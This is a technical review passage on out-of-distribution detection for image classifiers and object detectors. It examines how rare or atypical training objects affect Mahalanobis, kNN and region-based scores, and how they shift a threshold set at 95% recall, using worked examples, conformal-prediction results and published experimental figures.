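If unusual birds score badly because the network has seen few of them, earlier work suggests that training it harder on those few can make OOD detection worse. *Unleashing Mask* (2023) tracked image classifiers over 100 passes through their training data. On CIFAR-10, the FPR95 of the energy score was best around pass 60 and then got worse, even though the loss on ID test images was still falling. The network had become more confident about both known and unknown images. The training images that it learned only after pass 60 looked atypical, and the paper attributes the decline to memorising them.

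The proposed remedy makes a trained network forget those images. It first switches off a random share of the weights, which mostly disrupts the network's outputs on atypical images, and measures how much the average loss rises. It then fine-tunes the intact network until its loss settles near that higher level. A second version keeps the original weights fixed and learns which of them to switch off during OOD scoring.

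| Known classes | Version | FPR95, energy | AUROC, energy | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Original network | 42.69% | 92.07 | 94.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tuned weights | 33.29% | 93.73 | 92.80% |
| CIFAR-10 | Switched-off weights | 30.71% | 93.97 | 94.01% |
| CIFAR-100 | Original network | 78.46% | 76.29 | 74.86% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tuned weights | 74.05% | 76.22 | 64.55% |
| CIFAR-100 | Switched-off weights | 72.21% | 75.57 | 74.86% |

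FPR95 improves in every case, but on CIFAR-100, AUROC does not improve and tuning the weights lowers accuracy by ten points. On ImageNet, tuning lowered the average FPR95 of the energy score from 57.45% to 47.29%.

These gains show that the method can help, but not that atypical images caused the problem. Ordinary regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely, achieved some of the same effect. On a second architecture, a stronger weight penalty lowered FPR95 from 58.47% to 50.23%, the same result as switching off weights. Tuning the weights did better, at 40.40%.

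A more direct test took the network at pass 60 and trained it further on either typical or atypical images. With 200 CIFAR-10 images, FPR95 on the first architecture was 60.01% after training on typical images and 62.10% after training on atypical ones. On the second architecture, it was 59.93% and 66.41%. On CIFAR-100, the gaps for the two architectures were about 5 and 7 points. With 500 CIFAR-10 images, the gap on the first architecture shrank to about half a point.

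The direction of the effect is consistent, but the comparison has a confound. The network already classified all the typical images correctly, so training on them would have changed its weights little. It classified only 3.5% of the 200 atypical images correctly, so training on those would have changed the weights much more. Large changes from a small, hard set of images could harm OOD detection whether or not the images were atypical. A better test would have matched the two groups by how much they changed the weights.

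Later in 2023, Xu and colleagues used SCALE's r to estimate how characteristic each training image was of the known classes, then retrained with more weight on images with high r. Across their methods, they report AUROC gains of 1.85% on unknown classes that resemble the known ones and 0.74% on more distant ones. These gains fit the idea that typical examples help more, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of memorising atypical ones.

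All of these experiments used whole-image classifiers and measured the overall error rate, not the scores of individual atypical objects. A network that forgets its unusual training birds would presumably give a kiwi a higher OOD score at test time. If enough known objects got higher scores, the threshold would rise, and FPR95 could fall only if the scores of unknown objects rose by more.

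## Why do Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances sometimes rate an unusual object as unknown?

Distance scores compare a box's feature vector with those of training objects instead of using the logits, so a kiwi's weak bird logit does not affect its score. The kiwi is rated as known if its features are close enough to those of known objects. This depends on the reference point for the distance, which can be a class average, individual training objects or a region around them.

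### Distance to a class average

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, built the Mahalanobis score for image classifiers. For a detector, it takes four steps:

1. Run the trained detector over its training images and keep the feature vector and class of each detection.
2. Average the vectors of each class c to get its mean, μ_c.
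3. Subtract from every vector its own class mean, and compute from the remainders of all classes together one covariance matrix, Σ. It records how widely the features vary in each direction.
4. For a new box with feature vector f, compute the distance to every class mean and keep the smallest.

squared distance = min over c of (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

With a single feature, the Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations between the object and the mean. With many features, a deviation d along a principal direction with variance λ adds d²/λ to the squared distance. A deviation of 2 adds 4 where the variance is 1, but 400 where it is 0.01. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) highlights this extra weight on low-variance directions. A bird can therefore get a high score for a slight difference in a direction where training objects hardly vary.

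The Mahalanobis score assumes that each class forms one Gaussian cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. Lee and colleagues (2018) justify this by showing that such clouds would lead to class probabilities of exactly the softmax form. But a softmax classifier can also work well on features of other shapes. They also report that assigning images to the nearest class mean is about as accurate as the softmax classifier. This is good evidence that the means are in sensible places, but little evidence about the edges of the clouds, because a bird far from the bird mean still gets the right class if every other mean is farther away.

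The classes share one covariance matrix partly because some have too few samples to estimate their own. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) explains that a class needs more samples than feature dimensions for its own covariance matrix to have full rank. PASCAL-VOC's 215 dining tables are far too few for 1,024-dimensional features, but all its training objects together are enough. Even a pooled estimate can be unstable, so for PLUM, Lee and colleagues blend theirs with a matrix that has equal variance in every direction.

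Pooling the covariance can inflate distances for varied classes. The shared covariance is an average of the class covariances, weighted by class size (Müller and Hein, 2025, *Mahalanobis++*). In PASCAL-VOC, people would supply 37% of the weight and dining tables less than 2%. If birds spread twice as widely as the shared estimate, a bird two standard deviations from its own class mean gets a distance of 4, which marks it as unusual even though it is not especially unusual for a bird.

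### Distance to stored examples

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, drop the Gaussian assumption. They found that the features of each class failed a standard test of normality, although with many samples such a test also fails on small departures. Their kNN score works as follows:

1. Scale each training feature vector to length one and store all of them in a feature bank.
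2. Scale the new box's feature vector in the same way.
3. Measure its straight-line distance to every stored vector.
4. Sort the distances and use the k-th smallest as the OOD score.

The bank is not divided by class, and a class may have any shape or fall into several clusters. Ten penguins in a distant corner of feature space can make an eleventh look familiar, provided that k is no larger than ten. Sun and colleagues chose k by validation, and their choices are large compared with any such group:

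| Known classes | Training images per class | k | k as a share of one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 50 | 1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 200 | 40% |
| ImageNet-1k | About 1,000 | 1,000 | About 100% |

When k is 1,000 on ImageNet, no subgroup within a class is large enough to supply all the neighbours. The k-th neighbour of an unusual fish then has to come from the rest of its class or from other classes, so allowing a class to form several clusters makes little difference in practice.

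Storing only a random 1% of the ImageNet features and lowering k to 10 raised the average FPR95 only slightly, from 38.47% to 39.18%. But a subgroup of 50 images would have about a 60% chance of having no features in the smaller bank, and this loss would hardly change an average over all images.

### Distance to a region

*BAM* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2024) encloses the training features in box-shaped regions of feature space, which are unrelated to the boxes drawn on the image. For each class, it collects the 1,024-number feature vectors of the training detections and groups them with k-means clustering. It sets the number of groups to give a chosen average group size, between 100 and 300 vectors in one set of tests. The lowest and highest values of each feature within a group define the bounds of one region.

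A vector inside a region has distance zero. For a vector outside, BAM measures the distance to the nearest region by adding up how far each feature lies beyond that region's range. It enlarges the regions until they contain 95% of the ID vectors, and it flags a new detection that falls outside every region of its predicted class. The Mahalanobis and kNN scores ignore the predicted class. If the detector labels a cow "horse", BAM compares it only with horses and may flag it, but its Mahalanobis or kNN distance to other cows could be small.

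Wu and colleagues motivate BAM with a sketch in which pedestrians form more than one cluster and cars form one that is not round. In their tests on two driving datasets, BAM had a lower FPR95 than VOS in 16 of 18 comparisons. These results don't establish that the separate clusters lowered the FPR95, because VOS also differs from BAM in retraining the detector and using another kind of score. Varying the average group size from 100 to 300 had little effect.

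A single odd object can also enlarge a region defined by lowest and highest values. If k-means groups one strange bird with ordinary ones, the region expands to include it, and all the empty space in between counts as familiar.

### Five rare birds

Suppose that birds differ along only one feature. The training set has 95 typical birds whose values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the highest being about 2.3. It also has five birds of a rare kind, all at 5. The detector now boxes another rare bird at 5 and an unknown object at 3. (Scaling vectors to length one makes no sense with a single feature, so the example leaves it out.)

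The mean of all 100 training birds is 0.25, and their variance is

(95 × 1 + 5 × 25) / 100 − 0.25² ≈ 2.14

The standard deviation is therefore about 1.46. The Mahalanobis distance is (5 − 0.25) / 1.46 ≈ 3.2 for the new rare bird and (3 − 0.25) / 1.46 ≈ 1.9 for the unknown object.

| Score | New rare bird at 5 | Unknown object at 3 | Rated more foreign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 3.2 | 1.9 | Rare bird |
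| kNN distance, k = 3 | 0 | 1.1 | Unknown object |
| kNN distance, k = 6 | 2.7 | 1.5 | Rare bird |
| kNN distance, k = 10 | 3.4 | 1.7 | Rare bird |
| Regions, one for each kind of bird | 0 | 0.7 | Unknown object |
| Regions, one for all birds | 0 | 0 | Neither |

The Mahalanobis score fails because it measures distance from a mean that lies among the typical birds. The kNN score works up to k = 5. There are only five rare birds, so from k = 6 onward the kth neighbour is a typical bird and the distance jumps from 0 to 2.7. Real features would be less tidy, but a subgroup much smaller than k would have the same problem. A single region from about −2.3 to 5 would accept the rare bird, but it would also accept the unknown object in the gap.

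With a suitable k, kNN can rate these rare birds as known because the training set contains others like them. No choice of k will help with a bird that is strange in a way no training bird was. Sun and colleagues prove that kNN can match an ideal decision rule, but their proof assumes that unknown objects are equally likely to appear anywhere that known objects are sparse. Under that assumption, it is right to flag any object in a sparse region, so a one-off bird gets flagged too.

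Stored rare birds can also cause unknown objects to be rated as known. With k = 3, an unknown object at 4.9 has a kNN distance of only 0.1. Misclassified training detections can have the same effect. For PLUM, Lee and colleagues collect training features by the detector's predicted class, without ground-truth labels. If the detector classifies a camel in a training image as a horse, the camel's features enter the horse statistics. In a kNN bank built this way, a few such camels could give later camels low kNN distances.

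Whole classes can also have too few examples. Udayangani, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2025) write in *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection* that existing OOD methods for image classification perform worse on known classes with few training images.

### How atypical training objects change the reference

If we leave the five rare birds out of the training set, the standard deviation is 1 and the unknown object has a Mahalanobis distance of 3. Including them lowers the distance to 1.9. This does no harm by itself, because with one feature every distance shrinks by nearly the same factor, so the ranking stays almost the same.

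With two features, the ranking can change. Suppose the rare birds stand out only in the first feature and an ordinary bird lies at 2 in the second. Including the rare birds lowers the unknown object's distance from 3 to 1.9 but leaves the ordinary bird's at 2, so the ordinary bird now ranks as more foreign than the unknown object.

Sharing the covariance among classes weakens this effect. If birds make up 5% of the training objects and every other class has a variance of 1, the five rare birds raise the shared standard deviation only to about 1.03. The unknown object's distance stays at 2.7, well above the ordinary bird's, but the new rare bird's distance is 4.6 instead of 3.2. So in a detector with 20 classes, one rare kind of bird would barely affect the reference, and birds of that kind would be more likely to cause false alarms. The shared covariance would widen seriously only if there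 were extreme outliers, or outliers in many classes that deviate in the same direction.

*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that outliers do widen the covariance in image classifiers, which makes unknown images that lie in the same directions harder to detect. For each new image, the method takes f, the part of the image's feature vector that lies in the directions where training features vary least, and replaces the covariance Σ with Σ − ffᵀ. This should narrow the covariance along f while preserving the main structure of the training data.

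The table shows the average FPR95 over six OOD sets. The middle column is the ablation baseline, a Mahalanobis distance on features scaled to length one.

| Known classes and network | Mahalanobis | With scaled features | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 47.64% | 18.86% | 14.63% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 58.08% | 35.84% | 29.98% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 80.63% | 60.43% | 51.77% |
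| ImageNet, ViT | 27.11% | 33.16% | 26.94% |

For the first three networks, scaling the features already gives most of the improvement. On ViT, the full method is hardly better than the ordinary Mahalanobis distance. The last step also switches to the within-class covariance, which Guo and colleagues credit with a significant part of the gain on DenseNet and ViT. The ablation does not remove the outlying training images, so it cannot show that they were the cause.

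The explanation also works only if subtracting ffᵀ lengthens distances, which requires fᵀΣ⁻¹f to be below 1. Guo and colleagues report values far above 1 on ImageNet, where the subtraction shortens distances by amounts that differ from image to image. The subtraction can still improve the ranking, but not by making the distance more sensitive in the image's direction.

Atypical training objects affect a kNN score through the bank of stored training features. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call stored features far from the centre of the bank "extreme". In one feature of an ImageNet classifier, they found that extreme values were on average closer to the values for unknown images resembling the known classes than to the values for known images. For each feature, they compute the mean over the whole bank and a cut-off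 distance from that mean, then move any stored value beyond the cut-off back to it.

Clipping lowered kNN's FPR95 by 5.65 points on iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs that Liu and colleagues treat as close to the known classes. Performance on textures, which are much less similar to those classes, stayed the same or improved slightly. Stricter clipping eventually made the results worse, which Liu and colleagues attribute to lost information. The gain was much smaller for SSD, a method based on Mahalanobis distance. If outliers had badly inflated SSD's covariance, clipping would probably have helped it more, although Liu and colleagues suggest that the gain was small because their clipping boundaries fit SSD's assumptions poorly.

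An extreme value in this sense need not come from an atypical object. Clipping uses the mean of all classes together, so a feature that responds mainly to birds may have extreme values even for ordinary birds. When the extreme values do belong to a rare kind of object, clipping can increase the distance of new objects of that kind. In the invented example, a boundary at 2.8 would move the five stored rare birds from 5 to 2.8. With k = 3, the new rare bird's distance would rise from 0 to 2.2, and the unknown object's would fall from 1.1 to 0.2. The average FPR95 can therefore be lower even when a few unusual known objects are scored worse.

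### What scaling to length one changes

The length of a feature vector reflects how strongly the network responds overall, while its direction reflects which features respond. Müller and Hein found that length strongly influenced the Mahalanobis score of SwinV2-B, an ImageNet classifier. Images with longer vectors tended to get higher OOD scores, whether or not they belonged to a known class. A known image could therefore be rated as unknown just because the network responded strongly to it, and many unknown images were missed because the network responded weakly to them.

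The lengths of the feature vectors also varied far more, within and between classes, than they would if the classes were Gaussian with a shared covariance. Mahalanobis++ scales every vector to length one before computing the means, the covariance and the distance. For SwinV2-B, this roughly halved the average mismatch between the class variances and the shared variance, from 0.26 to 0.12 on the measure Müller and Hein use. It also lowered FPR95 on NINCO, the cleaned OOD set, from 58.2% to 31.3%. Average FPR95 across 44 ImageNet models and five OOD sets fell from 42.5% to 34.9%.

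Scaling matters even more for kNN. In the ImageNet tests by Sun and colleagues, FPR95 was close to 100% without scaling and about 38% with it.

Müller and Hein also looked at which known images SwinV2-B's score rejected at the 95% threshold. The rejected images came from 634 of the 1,000 classes before scaling and 728 after it. Their ideal is for rejections to come evenly from all 1,000 classes. But if each image had a 5% chance of rejection, with 50 images per class, only about 920 classes would lose at least one image. Scaling closes about a third of the gap between 634 and 920. False alarms still fall more heavily on some classes than others, as would be expected if those classes vary more than the shared covariance allows.

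Scaling feature vectors to unit length should help a known object whose features have an unusual strength but a typical pattern. It can't do much for a rare bird whose pattern is different, because the vector still points in a different direction from the bird mean. It also makes little difference when the lengths already fit the Gaussian model that Mahalanobis distance assumes. Two of the three models that did slightly worse with Mahalanobis++ were vision transformers whose training recipe already gave them nearly Gaussian features.

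The third was a ResNet-50, the type of backbone used in the benchmark's Faster R-CNN. Scaling raised its FPR95 from 49.5% to 52.0%. For another ResNet-50, trained with a contrastive loss that pulls images of the same class together, scaling improved FPR95 from 95.5% to 44.5%. The effect of scaling therefore depends on how the network was trained as well as on its design.

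## How do a few atypical objects move a threshold set at 95% recall?

A kiwi with a high OOD score causes one false alarm, which matters little among thousands of boxes. Atypical objects have a larger effect by raising the threshold, which all boxes share. Lee and colleagues obtained 17,155 ID detections on PASCAL-VOC, so a threshold set at 95% recall rejects about 858 of them. If 300 of those are atypical objects, only 558 can be ordinary ones, so the threshold has to rise until no more than 558 ordinary objects score above it. Any unknown object that scores between the old threshold and the new one is then accepted as ID.

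### The threshold equation

Let e be the share of ID detections that are atypical. Let F_typical(t) be the share of typical ID detections that score below t, and define F_atypical(t) and F_OOD(t) in the same way. The threshold is the value of t that solves

(1 − e) × F_typical(t) + e × F_atypical(t) = 0.95

and FPR95 is F_OOD(t) at that value. Clarkson, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination*, use the same mixture, a standard model in robust statistics, for calibration data in which a small share comes from a different source.

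The threshold rises most when every atypical object scores beyond it. F_atypical(t) is then zero, and the equation becomes

F_typical(t) = 0.95 / (1 − e)

With e at 2%, the check must accept 96.9% of typical objects to reach 95% overall. With e at 4% it must accept 99.0%, and with e at 4.9%, 99.9%. At 5%, the atypical objects make up all of the 5% that the check may reject, so it must accept every typical object, however high its score. *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* (Zhang, Zhang and He, 2026) derives this worst case for prediction intervals, whose width depends on a threshold of the same kind. The result holds for any contaminating distribution as long as e is below the share that the rule may reject.

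When the share of atypical objects, e, exceeds 5%, the check cannot reject all of them and still accept 95% of the total. The threshold has to move into the range of their scores until the check accepts enough of them. At e = 10%, accepting every typical object gives a recall of only 90%, so the check must also accept half of the atypical ones.

### A worked example

Suppose that the scores of each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curve for typical ID objects is centred at 0, the one for OOD objects at 2 and the one for atypical ID objects at 4, so the atypical objects look more foreign than most unknown ones. Solving the equation gives these results:

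| Atypical share of ID detections | Threshold | FPR95 | AUROC | Typical objects accepted | Atypical objects accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.64 | 36% | 92.1 | 95.0% | – |
| 2% | 1.87 | 45% | 90.4 | 96.9% | 2% |
| 4% | 2.25 | 60% | 88.8 | 98.8% | 4% |
| 5% | 2.62 | 73% | 87.9 | 99.6% | 8% |
| 6% | 3.09 | 86% | 87.1 | 99.9% | 18% |
| 10% | 4.00 | 98% | 83.7 | Nearly 100% | 50% |

The first percentage point of atypical objects adds about 4 points to FPR95, and the fifth adds about 13. The increases get larger because typical scores become sparser in the tail. For each additional atypical object beyond the threshold, roughly one more typical object must be accepted to keep recall at 95%. Near 1.64, raising the threshold by 0.1 brings in about 1% of the typical objects. Near 2.62, the same step brings in only about 0.1%, so the threshold must rise much more to accept the same number.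 As it rises, it also passes through the densest part of the OOD scores, around 2. Beyond about 6% atypical objects, FPR95 grows more slowly because few OOD objects remain above the threshold.

*When large n is not enough* (Prendergast and Staudte, 2015), a study of percentiles in income data, gives the general result that a small amount of contamination moves a percentile by an amount inversely proportional to the density of the data at that point. It also gives the breakdown point, the share of contamination beyond which bad values can push the estimate arbitrarily far. This is 50% for a median but only 5% for a 95th percentile, so a threshold at 95% recall is far less robust than a median.

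In the example, the threshold at e = 5% is 2.62 rather than infinity because the two groups of ID scores overlap. About 8% of the atypical objects score below 2.62, which leaves typical objects a little of the 5% of ID scores allowed above the threshold. If the atypical objects were centred at 10 instead of 4, the same share of them would push the threshold much higher.

Thin tails also make the threshold noisier. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (2024) points out that measured FPR and AUROC depend on which calibration examples a researcher happens to have. With 17,155 independent ID detections, the standard formula for the variance of a percentile gives the example's FPR95 a standard error of about 0.6 points when no objects are atypical and about 2.7 points when 5% are, counting only error from the threshold. Real detections from the same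 image are not independent, so the actual errors are probably larger.

### Which objects the check rejects

With e at 5%, 1,000 ID detections consist of 950 typical and 50 atypical objects. The threshold of 2.62 rejects 50 of them, as the rule requires, and about 46 of those are atypical and 4 are typical. The overall recall of 95% is the weighted average of 99.6% for typical objects and 8% for atypical ones.

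Suppose someone sets the threshold on typical objects only, at 1.64, and then uses the check on the full mixture. It rejects about 97 of the 1,000 ID detections: 47 or 48 typical ones and nearly all of the 50 atypical ones. Recall falls to 90.3%, and the false alarm rate is almost twice the 5% the user expected. In return, the check catches 64% of the unknown objects instead of 27%.

The higher threshold does little for the atypical objects that cause it. Raising it from 1.64 to 2.62 saves about 47 known objects from rejection, of which 43 are typical and only 4 are atypical. The atypical birds are rejected at both thresholds. The higher threshold nearly eliminates false alarms among typical objects, but it also lets many more unknown objects pass.

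### Why AUROC barely moves

In the same example, AUROC falls only from 92.1 to 87.9 at e = 5%, while FPR95 doubles. Because AUROC averages over pairs of detections, its value for a mixture of ID objects is simply a weighted average:

AUROC = (1 − e) × AUROC against typical objects + e × AUROC against atypical objects

An OOD object outscores a typical object 92.1% of the time and an atypical one 7.9% of the time. With e at 5%, AUROC is 0.95 × 92.1 + 0.05 × 7.9 = 87.9. Even if the atypical objects outscored every OOD object, they could lower AUROC by at most 5 points, because they appear in only 5% of the pairs. FPR95 has no such limit, because it is the share of OOD objects below a single threshold, and a small group of atypical objects can move that threshold a long way.

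In related work on anomaly detection, Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026) found in *Beyond Validity* that scoring functions with equal AUROC can differ by tens of percentage points in the share of anomalies they detect when the flagging rule allows very few false alarms.

The sensitivity of FPR95 also depends on which class a paper calls positive. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found that some papers treat ID as positive, others treat OOD as positive, and some don't state their choice. If OOD is positive, the threshold is the one that flags 95% of OOD objects, and FPR95 is the share of known objects flagged at that threshold, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) explains. In the worked example, this threshold is 0.36 whatever the value of e, because it depends only on the OOD scores.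 With OOD as positive, FPR95 starts at the same 36% but rises only to 39% when 5% of the ID objects are atypical. Two papers could therefore study the same detections and disagree about whether atypical objects seriously affect FPR95.

### The same effect as a ball

Wu and colleagues describe the effect geometrically, for a simple distance score:

1. Average the feature vectors of all the boxes in the ID calibration set to find a centre.
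2. Score each box by its straight-line distance from the centre, so that the accepted region is a ball whose radius is the threshold.
3. Start with a ball large enough to hold every box, and shrink it past one box at a time until 5% of the boxes lie outside.

Wu and colleagues make the argument for the Type 2 issue, the unlabelled camel in an ID image. A camel outside the ball takes up part of the 5% of objects allowed outside, so the ball stops shrinking sooner and stays larger. They call the effect of ID outliers analogous, and an atypical bird does affect the radius in the same way. But relabelling, which fixes the camel problem, doesn't help with the bird because its label is already correct.

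Strange birds may lie in only a few directions from the centre of the ball, but they increase its radius in every direction. An unknown object on the opposite side, far from any bird, can therefore be accepted. In a kNN check, the accepted region follows the stored training features more closely, but a higher threshold still extends the region around all of those features, including those of cars and bottles.

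The centre is an average that includes the far-out boxes, although the argument treats it as fixed. If these boxes make up 5% of the total and all lie in one direction, they pull the centre 5% of the way towards them. This slightly shortens their own distances and lengthens those of objects on the other side. Wu and colleagues note that the reasoning extends to Mahalanobis distance and to BAM, their region-based method. The threshold equation applies to these scores and to MSP and energy because it uses only the score distributions.

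### Conformal p-values and contaminated reference data

Statisticians have studied the same problem under the name of conformal outlier detection. The method compares a new object's score s with the scores of n reference objects that should all be normal, and computes a conformal p-value:

p = (1 + number of reference scores at or above s) / (n + 1)

A small p-value means few reference objects look as foreign as the new one. The rule flags the object if p is at most α, the false-alarm rate the user will accept. With the 20 invented ID scores from the start, which ran from 10 to 41, an object scoring 43 has p = 1/21, or about 0.048, so the rule flags it at α = 0.05. An object scoring 31 has two reference scores above it, so p = 3/21, or about 0.14, and it passes. The added 1 makes the rule slightly less likely to flag an object than a plain 95% threshold, but with thousands of reference objects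 the difference becomes negligible.

If the new object is normal and comes from the same source as the reference objects, the chance of a false alarm is at most α, whatever the shape of the score distribution. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, ask what happens to this guarantee when some of the reference objects are outliers. Suppose that there are n₀ inliers and n₁ outliers among the n reference objects. Let Q be the resulting threshold and F₁(Q) the share of those outliers with scores no higher than Q. Their Lemma 2.2 states that, for a new inlier,

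P(p ≤ α) ≤ α − [n₁ / (n₀ + 1)] × (1 − α − E[F₁(Q)])

where E is the average over random draws of the reference set.

The proof is mostly counting. Adding the new inlier to the reference objects gives n + 1 scores, of which at most α(n + 1) can lie beyond the threshold. Outliers take some of those places, so inliers can take only the rest. The new inlier is equally likely to have any of the n₀ + 1 ranks among the inliers, so its chance of a false alarm is at most the number of places left for inliers divided by n₀ + 1. Averaging over random draws gives the lemma.

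To apply the lemma to the worked example, count the typical objects as inliers and the atypical ones as outliers. With 10,000 ID detections, n₀ is 9,500 and n₁ is 500. The threshold is 2.62, and about 8.4% of the atypical objects score below it:

0.05 − (500 / 9,501) × (1 − 0.05 − 0.084) ≈ 0.05 − 0.0456 = 0.0044

By the lemma, the false-alarm rate among typical objects is therefore at most about 0.4%, which matches the 99.6% recall in the table. They match because solving the threshold equation for this rate gives the same formula, with e / (1 − e) in place of n₁ / (n₀ + 1). Unlike the equation, the lemma also holds for small samples and needs no assumption about the shapes of the curves.

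However, the meaning of this result depends on whether the outliers are mistakes in the reference set. Bashari and colleagues assume they are, like fraudulent transactions filed among legitimate ones, so for them a false-alarm rate of 0.4% instead of 5% shows that the check is too cautious and misses outliers it could have caught. The unlabelled camels are mistakes of this kind, but the strange birds are known objects, so the 95% recall target includes them. The false-alarm rate over all ID objects is exactly the intended 5%, and the threshold is therefore correct for the mixture, even though it lets more unknown objects through.

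Bashari and colleagues also measured the effect, using images from CIFAR-10 as inliers and images from six other datasets as outliers. With a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the actual rate was 0.8% when outliers made up 1% of the reference set, 0.5% when they made up 3% and 0.4% when they made up 5%. At 5%, a reference set with all the outliers removed would have let the check catch almost twice as many test outliers. (They go on to propose ways of trimming the reference set.)

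These real outliers are much less extreme than the invented ones. If we treat the lemma as an equality and solve it for F₁(Q), a drop from 1% to 0.4% implies that only about 12% of the contaminating images scored beyond the threshold, compared with 92% of the atypical objects in the worked example. A simulation in *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (Araz and Spannowsky, 2026) comes closer to the invented case. In that simulation, 5% contamination reduced a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% to about 0.9%, which implies that about 83% of the contaminating events lay beyond the threshold. The damage therefore depends on both the share of atypical objects in a dataset and how far out they score.

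Araz and Spannowsky also show that an overall rate can hide differences between groups. They simulated six groups whose background scores rose from one group to the next, and calibrated them all together. The overall false-alarm rate was right. The average p-value should have been 0.5 in every group, but it ranged from 0.66 in the lowest-scoring group to 0.33 in the highest. Similarly, a threshold set at 95% recall across all objects is likely to reject strange birds more than 5% of the time.

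### When the effect vanishes or reverses

The threshold rises only if the check accepts less than 95% of the atypical objects at the threshold set without them. If it accepts exactly 95%, the threshold stays the same, and if it accepts more, the threshold falls. Bashari and colleagues state the corresponding condition for their lemma as E[F₁(Q)] < 1 − α.

The condition depends only on the tail of the scores, so comparing averages can mislead. Suppose the atypical objects have the same average score as the typical ones, 0, but twice the standard deviation. More of them then score above 1.64, and if they make up 5% of the objects, the threshold rises to 1.72 and FPR95 rises from 36% to 39%. Clarkson and colleagues found the same pattern in a regression experiment, where contamination with a wider spread than the clean data made the prediction intervals too wide. Atypical objects that all score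 close to 1 have a higher average than typical ones, but they slightly lower the threshold because they fall below 1.64.

A few atypical objects can lower the threshold only slightly. It falls most when they all score below it. Typical objects then account for all the false alarms, and their false-alarm rate is 0.05 / (1 − e), where e is the share of atypical objects, or 5.3% when e is 5%. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) proves that contamination cannot raise the error rate above this level. In the worked example, the threshold would fall from 1.64 to 1.62 and FPR95 from 36% to 35%. If the same share of atypical objects scored at 4 instead, FPR95 would rise by 37 points.

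The direction in which the threshold moves depends on both the objects and the OOD score. The kiwi scores high on both MSP and energy, so a group of kiwis would tend to raise both thresholds. The faint silhouette of a bird has a high energy score, but its top class probability is 99.8%, so silhouettes would raise the energy threshold but not the MSP one. The five rare birds in the distance example have a high Mahalanobis score but a low kNN score with k = 3. An "atypical" group chosen for its appearance, or for its distance in one feature space, may therefore not move the threshold for some of the scores being compared.

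When the threshold rises, FPR95 changes only if some OOD objects score between its old and new values. In the worked example, having 5% of ID objects atypical moves the threshold from 1.64 to 2.62, regardless of the OOD scores. If the OOD scores are centred at 6, almost none fall in that gap, and FPR95 stays close to zero. If they are centred at 0, the score does not separate OOD objects from typical ID ones, and FPR95 rises from 95% to 99.6%. The largest increases occur between these extremes, when the score separates ID from OOD objects moderately well.

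## How much do measured error rates fall when atypical objects are removed?

He, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect directly in *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models*. This is the conference version of the "ID outliers" study described earlier, and a longer journal version followed in December 2025. They ran a YOLOv10 detector with PASCAL-VOC as the ID dataset and OpenImages as the source of unknown objects. For each of seven scores, they computed FPR95 with all the ID detections and again after removing each class's outliers with a box-plot rule. The OOD detections stayed the same, so any change in FPR95 comes from the change in threshold.

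All fourteen published rates are whole-number fractions of 1,717 OOD detections, which makes it possible to work out how many detections changed sides:

| Score | FPR95 with outliers | FPR95 without outliers | Extra OOD detections flagged, of 1,717 |
|---|---|---|---|
| kNN distance | 53.8% | 44.7% | 156 |
| BAM | 53.1% | 44.8% | 142 |
| SCALE | 68.0% | 63.0% | 87 |
| MSP | 71.6% | 68.0% | 63 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.6% | 84.1% | 8 |
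| Maximum logit | 92.2% | 92.1% | 2 |
| Energy | 93.1% | 93.0% | 1 |

Removing atypical objects lowers the error rate by about nine percentage points for the kNN distance and by almost nothing for energy. kNN improves the most, but it still accepts 767 of the 1,717 OOD detections (about 45%). On this detector, atypical objects explain some of the errors made by the best-performing scores but almost none of those made by the worst.

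Some of the accepted detections are probably correct, because the experiment seems to have kept the images that contain known objects. The 220 known objects found in this OpenImages set made up 12.75% of the detections, which implies a total of about 1,725, very close to 1,717. Accepting those objects counts as an error in both columns, so both sets of rates are probably too high, but the difference between them should be affected much less.

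### What the box-plot rule removes

The usual box-plot rule treats a value as an outlier if it exceeds the upper quartile by more than 1.5 times the distance between the upper and lower quartiles, the values below which 75% and 25% of the data lie. He and colleagues apply a rule of this kind to feature distances within each class. They give neither the multiplier nor the number of objects removed, and both matter for interpreting the result.

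The share removed depends on the shape of the distribution. If distances follow a bell curve, the usual rule removes only 0.35% of the objects at the upper end. If they follow an exponential distribution, which has a longer tail, the quartiles are 0.288 and 1.386 times the mean. The cut-off is then

1.386 + 1.5 × (1.386 − 0.288) ≈ 3.03

times the mean, and 4.8% of the objects lie beyond it. With a multiplier of 3, which some analysts use to pick out only extreme values, the share falls to 0.9%. An exponential distribution has no separate group of strange objects. It simply has a long tail, and the rule cuts the end off.

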